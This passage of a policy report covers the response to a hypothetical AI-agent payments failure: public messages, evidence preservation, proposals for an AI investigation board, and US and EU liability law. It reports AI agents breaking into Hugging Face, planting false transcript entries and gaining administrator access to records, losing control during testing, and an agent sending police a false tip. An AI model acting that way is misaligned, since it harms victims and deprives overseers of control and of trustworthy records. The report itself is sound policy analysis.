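The apparent contradiction between "no immediate threat" and "immediately accelerate" was avoidable. Both can be true, because spies already store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A military secret that must be kept for 20 years is therefore at risk now, while a password that its owner will change next month probably is not. A public message should explain this alongside the reassurance and tell households what to do, which is mostly to install software updates as they arrive.

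### Choices to settle before a failure

Officials can usually report the facts of a failure quickly and wait to explain the cause until they are certain of it. In an early message, they should state what has happened, what remains unknown, what people should do now and when the next message will come. They can safely leave out the cause unless it changes what people should do.

The payments firm will know about the failure first, so it has to speak first, but it should not remain the main speaker because it has an interest in playing down the failure. Governments also face distrust. Soghoian points out that many cryptographers regard the NSA as malicious, even though it was the most useful source of technical information that week, and benefit claimants who have fought the benefit agency may feel similarly about it. Pennsylvania's eventual division of work is a good model. The firm and the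 developer would answer technical questions, the recovery lead would tell people what to do, and local charities would pass the advice on to people who distrust both the companies and the government.

Company lawyers may object to any statement that could become an admission in court, though the law offers some protection. In England and Wales, the Compensation Act 2006 provides that an apology or an offer of redress is not by itself an admission of negligence. British Columbia goes further and keeps apologies out of evidence even when they admit fault. Many American states protect only expressions of sympathy, mostly those made by doctors.

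The evidence on whether candour leads to more claims is mixed. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation, the rate of new claims fell by about a third, although claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time. But in 2019 Benjamin McMichael and colleagues found that state apology laws on their own did not reduce malpractice claims and may have increased some of them. Either way, a firm can tell people most of what they need to know on the first day, including that their wages are late and where to get food, without accepting blame.

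The firm's app, helpline and mailing list may depend on the same agents that have failed, so engineers should check these channels before anyone uses them to send warnings. Forged messages will also circulate. Within a day of the CrowdStrike outage, criminals were offering fake repairs, and many worried people would read a text that begins "Claim your missing wages here". Official messages should therefore contain no links and should direct people to a phone number they already have, such as the one on their bank card or last benefit letter. The state should number every message and keep copies on its website and in public libraries, so that anyone can check whether a text is real.

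Telephone lines also need planning. If one in ten of the 200,000 people who miss a payment on the first day calls for five minutes, the calls will occupy about 208 staff for an eight-hour shift. A recorded message can answer most of these calls. Texts are much cheaper. At an assumed cent each, texting all 2 million people costs $20,000, which the state recovers if the text prevents five knock-on losses of $4,000 each.

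### Three messages for the worked case

Suppose the failure begins at 8 a.m. on a Monday. By 10 a.m., about 17,000 people have missed a payment, and nobody knows why. There is no recovery lead yet, so the payments firm and the state benefit agency send the first message together.

> This is message 1 from the state benefit agency and the company that handles its payments, sent Monday at 10 a.m. Some benefit and wage payments due in this state today have not arrived. We do not yet know why, or how long the problem will last. Money already in your account is safe. You do not need to reapply for anything. If you receive money you were not expecting, please leave it in your account. If you cannot buy food or medicine today, call 211. We will never text you a link or ask for your password. We will send the next message at 2 p.m. today.

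The number 211 already connects callers in most of the United States to local social services. The firm must ask the banks to confirm the sentence about money already in accounts before sending it, and should leave it out if they are unsure.

By Tuesday morning, 200,000 people have gone unpaid. The director of the state emergency office has not yet declared a recovery but can already speak for the state. The second main message is mainly about rent and medicine.

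> This is message 5 from the state emergency office, sent Tuesday at 8 a.m. About 200,000 people in this state have missed a benefit or wage payment since yesterday morning. Some of the money went to the wrong accounts. More people will miss payments today, and we do not know when the problem will end. If your payment is late, tell your landlord or lender today and show them this notice. You can get a printed copy at any public library. If you cannot pay for food, medicine or heating, call 211 or go to your county benefit office, which is open until 8 p.m. If someone else's money is in your account, leave it there and call the number on your bank card. We will send the next message at 1 p.m. today.

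By Friday morning, 800,000 payments have come due. The recovery lead has had emergency powers since Wednesday, and staff have sent 400,000 emergency payments.

> This is message 14 from the state recovery lead, sent Friday at 8 a.m. About 800,000 people have missed a payment since Monday. We have sent 400,000 emergency payments. If you receive a benefit for people with low savings, your emergency payment will come automatically. Anyone else who cannot cover this week's rent or food can ask for one at a county benefit office or by calling the number on their last benefit letter. You repay nothing until your missing payment arrives. If you cannot repay it all then, you can pay $50 a month. The missing payments all went through AI agents that the payments company uses, and investigators are still finding out what went wrong. If the delay has cost you money, please keep your letters and receipts.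 You do not need to sign anything to get an emergency payment. We will send the next message at 5 p.m. today.

The state should test drafts like these beforehand on people who receive benefits, and have translations ready. It should also draft a correction in advance. If staff have actually sent only 300,000 payments, the 5 p.m. message should give the right number first, explain how the mistake happened, and tell people still waiting whether they need to do anything.

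## Preserving evidence and finding the cause

On the Friday of the worked case, nobody knows why the payments failed, and the companies involved have reasons to disagree. The developer can blame the instructions that the payments firm gave its agents, and the firm can blame a change in the model. Their insurers can wait for an answer before paying anything towards the $800 million of losses. Unless they all trust the same account of the cause, they can settle only by guessing what a court would decide.

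Companies sometimes pay before an investigation ends. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks, about 20 months before federal investigators published their findings. But that case involved one death and one obvious company. With 100,000 claims and two companies blaming each other, neither gains by paying first. A government could pay evicted tenants early, since they would need to show only that the failure delayed their wages. It would still need evidence of the cause to recover the money from the right company.

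### What to keep and how it gets lost

An agent's failure often has several causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort them into three groups in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. System factors include the model's training and the software around it. Contextual factors include an unclear task, a faulty tool or malicious text the agent came across. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes, such as overlooking an input or choosing a bad course of action. The term does not imply that agents think as people do. Each group leaves traces in different records, most of which are easy to lose.

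| Record | Who usually has it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and its settings | Developer | The developer updates or retires the model |
| Prompts (the text given to the model), including standing instructions | Developer and deployer | Automatic deletion, or a contract under which the developer keeps nothing |
| Logs of the agents' actions and written reasoning | Developer and deployer | Automatic deletion, restarted machines, removal of personal data |
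| Tool permissions and passwords | Deployer | Engineers replace them while containing the fault |
| The deployer's own settings and checks | Deployer | Engineers change them to fix the fault |
| Staff decisions | Both companies | Chat messages expire, and lawyers claim privilege over later accounts |

Automatic deletion is the most urgent problem. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers contracts under which the companies normally stored nothing. Suppose the payments failure began with a change of settings 25 days before the first missed payment. Under a 30-day rule, the logs from the day of the change would be deleted five days after that missed payment. If wrong decisions came to light after three years, 30 days of logs would cover less than 3% of the period.

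Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for longer where agents handle riskier work, such as financial decisions. Storage is cheap. If each of the 2 million payments generated 100 kilobytes of logs, storing all 200 gigabytes would cost about $4 a month at two cents a gigabyte.

Privacy is a better reason to delete these logs, which contain names, wages and bank details. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI objected, and the court lifted the general order that autumn. A preservation order for a payments failure can be much narrower because it needs to cover only the payment agents. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping complete ones for investigators who ask.

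Legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers and, in the United States, much of what a company prepares for a lawsuit. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a court can still demand the raw logs. But privilege affects what people write down. In 2023, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than 60 interviews and found that lawyers managing the response to a data breach often told technical investigators not to write a report, which means that the first people to see the evidence may never record their explanation.

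Containment can also destroy evidence, because engineers repair a system by changing it. They should copy the settings and permissions first if this takes only minutes. If the agents are misdirecting 10,000 payments a day, about 70 more will go to the wrong accounts during a ten-minute delay. A delay that short is probably worth it to preserve records that may determine who pays $800 million, but a delay of several hours would not be.

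The recovery lead should have a one-page preservation order ready, instructing the payments firm, the developer and the banks to stop automatic deletion, keep the model version in working order and save staff messages. The order includes the banks because, as *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out, a deployer's logs and a tool provider's logs reveal different things. Here the firm is the deployer, and its logs contain the instruction an agent sent, while the logs of the bank, as tool provider, contain the instruction that arrived.

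Existing law is less specific. American companies must preserve relevant records once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, but courts reserve the harshest penalties for deliberate destruction of electronic records. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would require a company to preserve a model's weights and telemetry (the data it sends back about its operation), but only when the company is under a government order. The earliest logs might be gone before officials issued one.

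### The transport-safety model

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the usual model for investigating a failure without taking sides. It determines the probable causes of transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent others, but it cannot fine anyone or force a regulator to adopt its recommendations.

Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974, because investigators may have to criticise the department's own regulators. This mattered after an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the design of the airspace posed an intolerable risk. The department's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was responsible for that design.

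The US National Transportation Safety Board relies on the companies it investigates for technical help. It names the airline, the manufacturer and others as "parties", whose engineers help collect and check facts. Parties may propose conclusions, but the board's staff do the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause. Parties must also follow rules on publicity. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash after the company published its own account of the crash, although Tesla said it had withdrawn.

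Lawyers, insurers and people claiming damages cannot represent a party to the investigation. This separates the investigation from litigation, at least formally, but it also means that a manufacturer has representatives in the investigation while bereaved families do not. In a study published around 2000, RAND researchers led by Cynthia Lebow warned that parties expecting to be sued have a conflict of interest, and recommended that the board use more outside experts.

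US law also bars people suing for damages from using the board's final report as evidence. They may still use the investigators' factual reports. Investigators may testify about what they observed but may not give opinions on the cause. Engineers can therefore help the board with less fear that its conclusions will be used against their employer in court, but claimants have to hire their own experts to prove the cause again.

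A government copying this rule for AI should exempt compensation schemes, which pay many victims outside ordinary lawsuits. Otherwise a scheme might have to spend a year repeating work the government had already paid for.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face agents

No such board existed for AI when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that a coalition of policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation. The most detailed outside inquiry happened because OpenAI agreed to it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of that inquiry with unusual openness.

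On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They found their data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. METR published its report on 26 August. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used, and conversations with nine of its researchers. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems directly.

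The scope was also narrow, ending on 13 July and excluding the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. METR could therefore describe what the agents had done but could not assess whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, which a court would most want to know.

METR tested how complete its records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its records covered slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity. The transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, and at least 7% contained false entries that agents had planted. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board's records, but could not rule it out because agents had gained administrator access to the system before OpenAI copied the records. Logs that may become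 evidence should be stored where the agents cannot reach them.

The investigators also had too much material to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis, and some of the agents' errors went unnoticed for a while. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in their work but was not confident it would have caught any.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the engagement. METR said it knew of no important omissions beyond those it had marked. It also acknowledged that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. This is a good argument for having investigators who do not need an invitation.

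OpenAI published its own findings the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It had asked CrowdStrike to validate the main findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

### Proposals for an AI investigation board

Before the Hugging Face break-in, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had already proposed an AI equivalent of the NTSB, an independent agency that would find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend improvements. In September 2026 Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of LawAI set out a fuller version, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length. Their proposed federal body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts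 such as METR. It would investigate only after a clear trigger, limit each investigation to the incident that prompted it and protect some confidential information.

Congress has several related bills. A bill from Senator Ed Markey would create a board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill from November would set up a joint cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board limited to cyberattacks might have no authority to investigate the worked case, which involves no attack.

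Some proposals depart from the NTSB model. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes involving a government agency in changing a company's safety procedures after an incident. This answers the complaint that a board is too weak if it can only make recommendations. But an agency that had approved a company's procedures would later have to investigate whether they were adequate, which is the conflict Congress removed in 1974. A smaller proposal in Utah asks companies that join the state's AI testing programme to pledge to publish their investigation findings, according to StateScoop.

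Critics can reasonably object that a new board would duplicate existing work. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reported that California's attorney-general is already suing OpenAI and that Republicans in Congress complain that federal agencies are not enforcing current laws. Lawsuits, however, focus on whether a particular defendant committed a violation, and may settle before anyone explains the cause. Arnold and Llerena would reduce the overlap by giving one agency priority.

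Staffing is a harder problem. The NTSB covers every form of transport with a small workforce, which fell from 445 people in the 2024 financial year to 416 by September 2025, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*. AI companies pay far more than governments, so a new board would have to borrow many of its specialists, some from the companies' rivals.

A board might also be too slow. The NTSB's investigation of the Washington collision took about a year and produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). In that time, a developer may retire the model under investigation. But the NTSB issued urgent recommendations within about two months, and an AI board could do the same.

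The United States has tried something similar for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security, had members from government and industry but no power to compel evidence. Even without that power, it did useful work on a breach at Microsoft. In 2023 the company published a probable explanation of how Chinese hackers had stolen a key and used it to get into US officials' email, but admitted that it no longer had the logs to confirm it. Microsoft corrected that account in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members in the middle of another investigation. An AI board would need a law establishing it, its own budget, members with fixed terms and the power to demand records.

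### Publishing early without spoiling a trial

The public wants an explanation within days of a failure, but a trial may be years away. Three days after OpenAI's admission, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported pressure for a fuller account, while OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete. Early publication helps other companies fix the same fault, but it can also lead witnesses to adjust their memories and company lawyers to tell staff to say nothing.

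A short factual report avoids most of this. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report about 30 days after an accident, giving the known facts without stating a probable cause. For the payments failure, a 30-day report could give the dates, the number of late and misdirected payments, the systems involved and the open questions. Publishing the underlying evidence needs more care. In May 2026 the NTSB suspended public access to its investigation files after people used AI to reconstruct protected cockpit recordings from images in the files, according to the OECD's *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026). Similarly, people might be able to work out whose wages are in the payment logs even after the names are removed.

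Governments can also protect what people tell investigators. After an aircraft crashed at the Shoreham air show in England in 2015, killing 11 people, police asked for evidence that accident investigators had collected. The High Court let them have the cockpit film but not the pilot's interviews. A US bill would give companies some of this protection. Materials that a developer created only to prepare an incident report could not be used against it in court, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9477*.

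Protecting testimony can make later prosecutions harder. In 1987, Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran–Contra affair, immunity for his testimony. An appeals court later set aside his convictions because that testimony might have influenced trial witnesses. Legislators should therefore protect interviews but keep logs, settings and messages from before the failure available to courts, so that a company cannot hide an old record by handing it to an investigator.

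A judge can appoint a neutral custodian to hold one verified copy of the records, which investigators, claimants and companies all examine under the same rules. This prevents arguments about whose copy is genuine, though the parties may still dispute access. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, investigators kept the well's failed safety valve at a NASA site, and the US Chemical Safety Board complained that employees of the valve's manufacturer and owner were helping to handle it during testing. A judge can appoint a custodian only once there is a court case, and the first lawsuit may arrive weeks after the failure, so the state should hold the copy until a judge takes over.

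### Which records would settle the worked case

| What may have failed | Records that would show it | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model version and settings; prompts and data for a sample of wrong payments; the agents' reasoning; the developer's list of recent changes | Developer and payments firm |
| The agents' permissions | Accounts and tools each agent could use; limits on payments and changes of bank details; passwords used; instructions the banks received | Payments firm and banks |
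| The firm's checks | Rules on human approval; alerts and the time staff opened them; tests before the last update; messages in which staff decided to carry on | Payments firm |

Investigators need to know whether an agent was using an employee's access or had its own identity, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends documenting. If it used a manager's account, the bank's records might show an unauthorised payment as approved by a person. The agents' written reasoning is also useful, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

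Investigators can test the model more directly by replaying payments in a copy of the system that isn't connected to real banks. Suppose they replay the same 1,000 payments four times, once for each combination of the old or new model with the firm's old or new settings. These invented results show how many payments go wrong each time.

| | Firm's old settings | Firm's new settings |
|---|---|---|
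| Old model | 2 | 3 |
| New model | 4 | 50 |

Chance alone would not explain the 50 errors. If the true rate were one in 20, about 95% of such tests would produce between 36 and 64 errors. Yet almost no errors occur when the new model runs with the old settings or the old model runs with the new ones. The developer and the payments firm could each say truthfully that its change was harmless when tested alone. Investigators would need the test records and staff messages to find out whether anyone had tried the two changes together before 2 million people's payments depended on them.

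## Working out who is liable

The replay can show that the new model and the firm's new settings together caused the failure, but not who must pay. An evicted tenant's lawyer still has to find a legal ground for a claim that fits the facts, and each ground requires different proof.

### Three grounds for a claim

A defendant is negligent if they owe someone a duty of care and harm them by failing to take reasonable care. The tenant's lawyer would have to show what a careful company would have done, such as testing the two changes together, and that this would have prevented the harm.

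Product liability makes suppliers responsible for harm from defective products. In 1963 California's Supreme Court held a manufacturer liable for a faulty home woodworking machine without proof that it had been careless, and most American states adopted the rule. But when a claim is about a product's design or a missing warning, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative existed, so much of the dispute is again about whether the manufacturer took enough care.

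Strict liability holds someone responsible for harm however careful they were. Product liability is partly strict, but in debates about AI, "strict liability" usually means a broader rule for dangerous activities. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must compensate anyone the animal hurts, whatever precautions the owner took.

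| Ground | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Released or updated the model without reasonable tests | Ran it without adequate checks, or ignored alerts | Gave careless instructions |
| Product liability | Supplied a defective model, if the law counts it as a product | Sold a defective product built on the model | Rarely liable, because users supply nothing |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Only if courts or legislators class advanced AI as abnormally dangerous | The same | Unlikely |

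Companies sometimes argue that users should have checked the AI's work. In June 2026, a German court rejected this argument from Google and held the company liable for its AI search summaries, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). Google built the system and published its output, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer.

The users in the worked case, the benefit agencies and employers that send the payments firm their lists, probably did nothing careless. But employers are usually still legally required to pay wages on time when a contractor fails, so a worker may find it simpler to claim the wages from the employer than from either company. That claim would rarely cover the cost of an eviction.

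### Where claims may fail

Courts usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the replay, undoing either company's change removed more than 90% of the errors. That makes it hard for either company to deny causing the failure, but the result can't justify a 60/40 split of the blame. A judge or jury would have to set the split by deciding how careless each company was.

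Proving that the failure harmed a particular person can be harder. About 500 of the 2 million people would have died during those 10 days anyway. Even if all 200 people in the case's most serious category also died, bringing the total to 700, the chance that the failure caused any particular death would be 29% based on statistics alone. Civil courts generally require more than 50%. Families with good medical records could still win, but if someone died of a heart attack in a cold flat, there might be no proof either way.

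In negligence, the harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable. Courts often require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so developers may not succeed by arguing that nobody could have predicted what an AI agent would do. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when one exploded. Britain's House of Lords allowed the claim because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. A payments firm can foresee that an unreliable agent will send money to the wrong place. What staff knew also matters, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect AI lawsuits to draw on a historic paper trail.

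The rule on purely financial loss is a greater obstacle in the worked case. Courts commonly refuse negligence claims for lost money when the defendant has not injured the claimant or damaged the claimant's property, mainly because one accident could otherwise produce almost unlimited claims. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule against businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of households out of the area. Courts make exceptions for some special relationships, and might find one between a payments firm and the people it pays. If they did not, the rule could block claims for all $400 million of knock-on losses.

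Contracts can limit claims too. Software suppliers often cap what they owe a customer at a year's fees. If the payments firm paid the developer $5 million a year under such a contract, it might recover only $5 million, however much it had paid to victims. The cap would not normally bind the victims, because they never signed the contract. But some victims may have waived their right to sue in their own contracts.

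### European law from December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that substantially modifies a product becomes liable as its manufacturer, so a payments firm that retrained a model might take on the developer's duties as well as its own.

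The directive eases the problem of proof in several ways.

- Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets.
- The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
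- If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must presume that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but they still give it a strong reason to keep its logs, because it could lose the case if the logs are missing.

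When several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive lets the victim claim the full amount from any of them. It also stops companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to victims. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. A family whose heating failed might have a claim if a court treated the payment system as a product and not a service. A tenant who lost a flat because wages came late generally could not claim under the directive.

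In 2022 the European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bring fault-based claims under national law, including claims for financial loss where national law already allowed them. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

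Recent incidents have revived the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system. Jahangir also raised harm done during testing. This is a gap because a company can defend itself under the product directive by showing that it never put the product on the market or into service. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive in any case, because only individuals can.

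*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's centrist parties disagree about bringing the rules back. A Green member argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in someone's house. Product law already covers exploding chargers, so the comparison supports liability in general more than it supports a new directive. The stronger case for a new directive concerns people who have lost money but were not injured.

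### American law and the federal proposals

In the United States, claims over AI mostly depend on state law, and courts have not agreed on whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over her son's suicide against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI, but only where the claims concerned the app's design. Kahn noted that Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October 2026. So a claimant can have a good legal argument against a company that cannot pay.

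Under a California law in force since January 2026, companies that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Neither SB 53, the state's reporting law, nor New York's RAISE Act gives victims a new right to sue.

Members of Congress have proposed different changes. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish specified information. On 30 September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate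 Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think this would work better than new rules. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law might not be strong enough, and that few precedents show how careful developers must be or who pays for damage caused by rogue agents.

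On 9 October the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents at once and take "swift, decisive action to remedy any and all harm". Anthropic had just revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn calls the demand the closest the administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI developers. It is still a weak basis for compensation, because the task force threatened unspecified consequences, did not define "remedy", and gave victims no way to enforce the demand. A developer could plausibly comply by repairing a hacked server without paying the people whose records were on it.

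### The argument over strict liability

The proposals gained support in October 2026 because they would remove the hardest part of a negligence case, the argument over what a careful developer would have done, where the developer has most of the evidence. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to run fewer dangerous tests, whereas a negligence rule mainly rewards them for running each test carefully. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil argued for treating the training and release of some advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, and for punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes.

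The editorial *AI companies must be held liable* (Daily Press, 2026) argues that liability is an effective incentive for companies to behave responsibly. *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026) adds that it is fair for the companies seeking vast revenues from AI to bear its risks.

Kahn lists three drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, it might curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The worry about open-source AI is reasonable, because someone who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot monitor its users or withdraw it after a failure. A developer that must pay for the mistakes of a customer, such as a payments firm, may prefer to run the payments itself. That would make blame easier to assign but leave more services dependent on a few companies.

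Strict liability might fail to deter because no company can pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The public's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $100 million, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, though insurers may not offer enough cover.

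On balance, strict liability makes most sense when a developer's own agents escape from a test, because no customer or user shares the blame and the victims cannot protect themselves. It would help the victims of the payments failure less, because they would still have to prove causation and a court might refuse to compensate a purely financial loss. Legislators who adopt strict liability should therefore specify which financial losses it covers.

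### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney-general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI misled users and the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, the company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

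The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to a safe environment. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, the state wants an injunction (an order to stop the harm), disgorgement (giving up profits) and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty could vary enormously depending on how violations are counted. Counting one for each of 80 losses of control would make it $200,000. Californian courts have sometimes counted one for each person deceived, which would make it $2.5 billion for a million people.

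OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. A spokesperson said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted documents.

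The victims would probably receive nothing directly. Stanciuc's list of remedies does not include damages. A court would measure disgorgement by what OpenAI gained, and the civil penalties would go to public funds. Nuisance law can produce money for repairs. In 2019, for example, three companies agreed to pay $305 million towards removing hazards from old lead paint in Californian homes, but that money did not compensate the children the paint had poisoned. A similar fund might pay to secure systems that OpenAI's agents had entered, but it probably would not pay the employees whose names, birth dates and addresses some of the agents reached.

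Florida has asked for more in its June 2026 suit over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, which includes claims of negligence and strict liability and seeks damages as well as penalties, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). But the state is the claimant, so families would not necessarily receive the money.

The Californian case has barely begun. On 22 November Bonta repeated in a newsletter the accusation that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Unless the companies settle first, the court must decide whether testing an AI model can be a public nuisance.

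### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike over the July 2024 outage shows how a contract can limit compensation even when the loss is large. Delta puts its losses at about $500 million. Its contract limits CrowdStrike's liability to "single-digit millions" of dollars, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, so an ordinary contract claim might recover less than 2% of the losses. The limit would not apply if Delta proved gross negligence, which in Georgia roughly means failing to take even the care that a careless person would.

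In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, as Reuters reported in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the fault by testing the update on a single computer. Ellerbe also let a computer trespass claim proceed but dismissed part of the fraud claim. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

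The ruling is only modestly encouraging for Delta, because a Georgia judge can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain to fail (Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*). CrowdStrike points out that Georgia restricts claims outside the contract for purely financial loss. The judge let the gross negligence claim proceed despite that rule because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship", which courts rarely find between two businesses (FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*).

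The two sides were still gathering evidence in March 2026, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's annual report. CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million of expenses from the outage over two financial years, after allowing for insurance. It described its settlement offers to certain customers as "immaterial", and insurance covered all of them.

Passengers have done worse than Delta. A federal court in Texas dismissed their negligence and public nuisance claims in June 2025, mainly because a federal law on airline services overrode them. Their appeal was pending when CrowdStrike filed its report. A law written for another purpose may similarly block claims by people who lose money in an AI failure.

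In the worked case, the payments firm would be in Delta's position. It could escape the cap by showing that the developer had been grossly negligent, perhaps by finding messages in which the developer's staff decided to skip a test. But if the firm had skipped its own tests, the developer would use the firm's records against it.

### Dividing the $800 million

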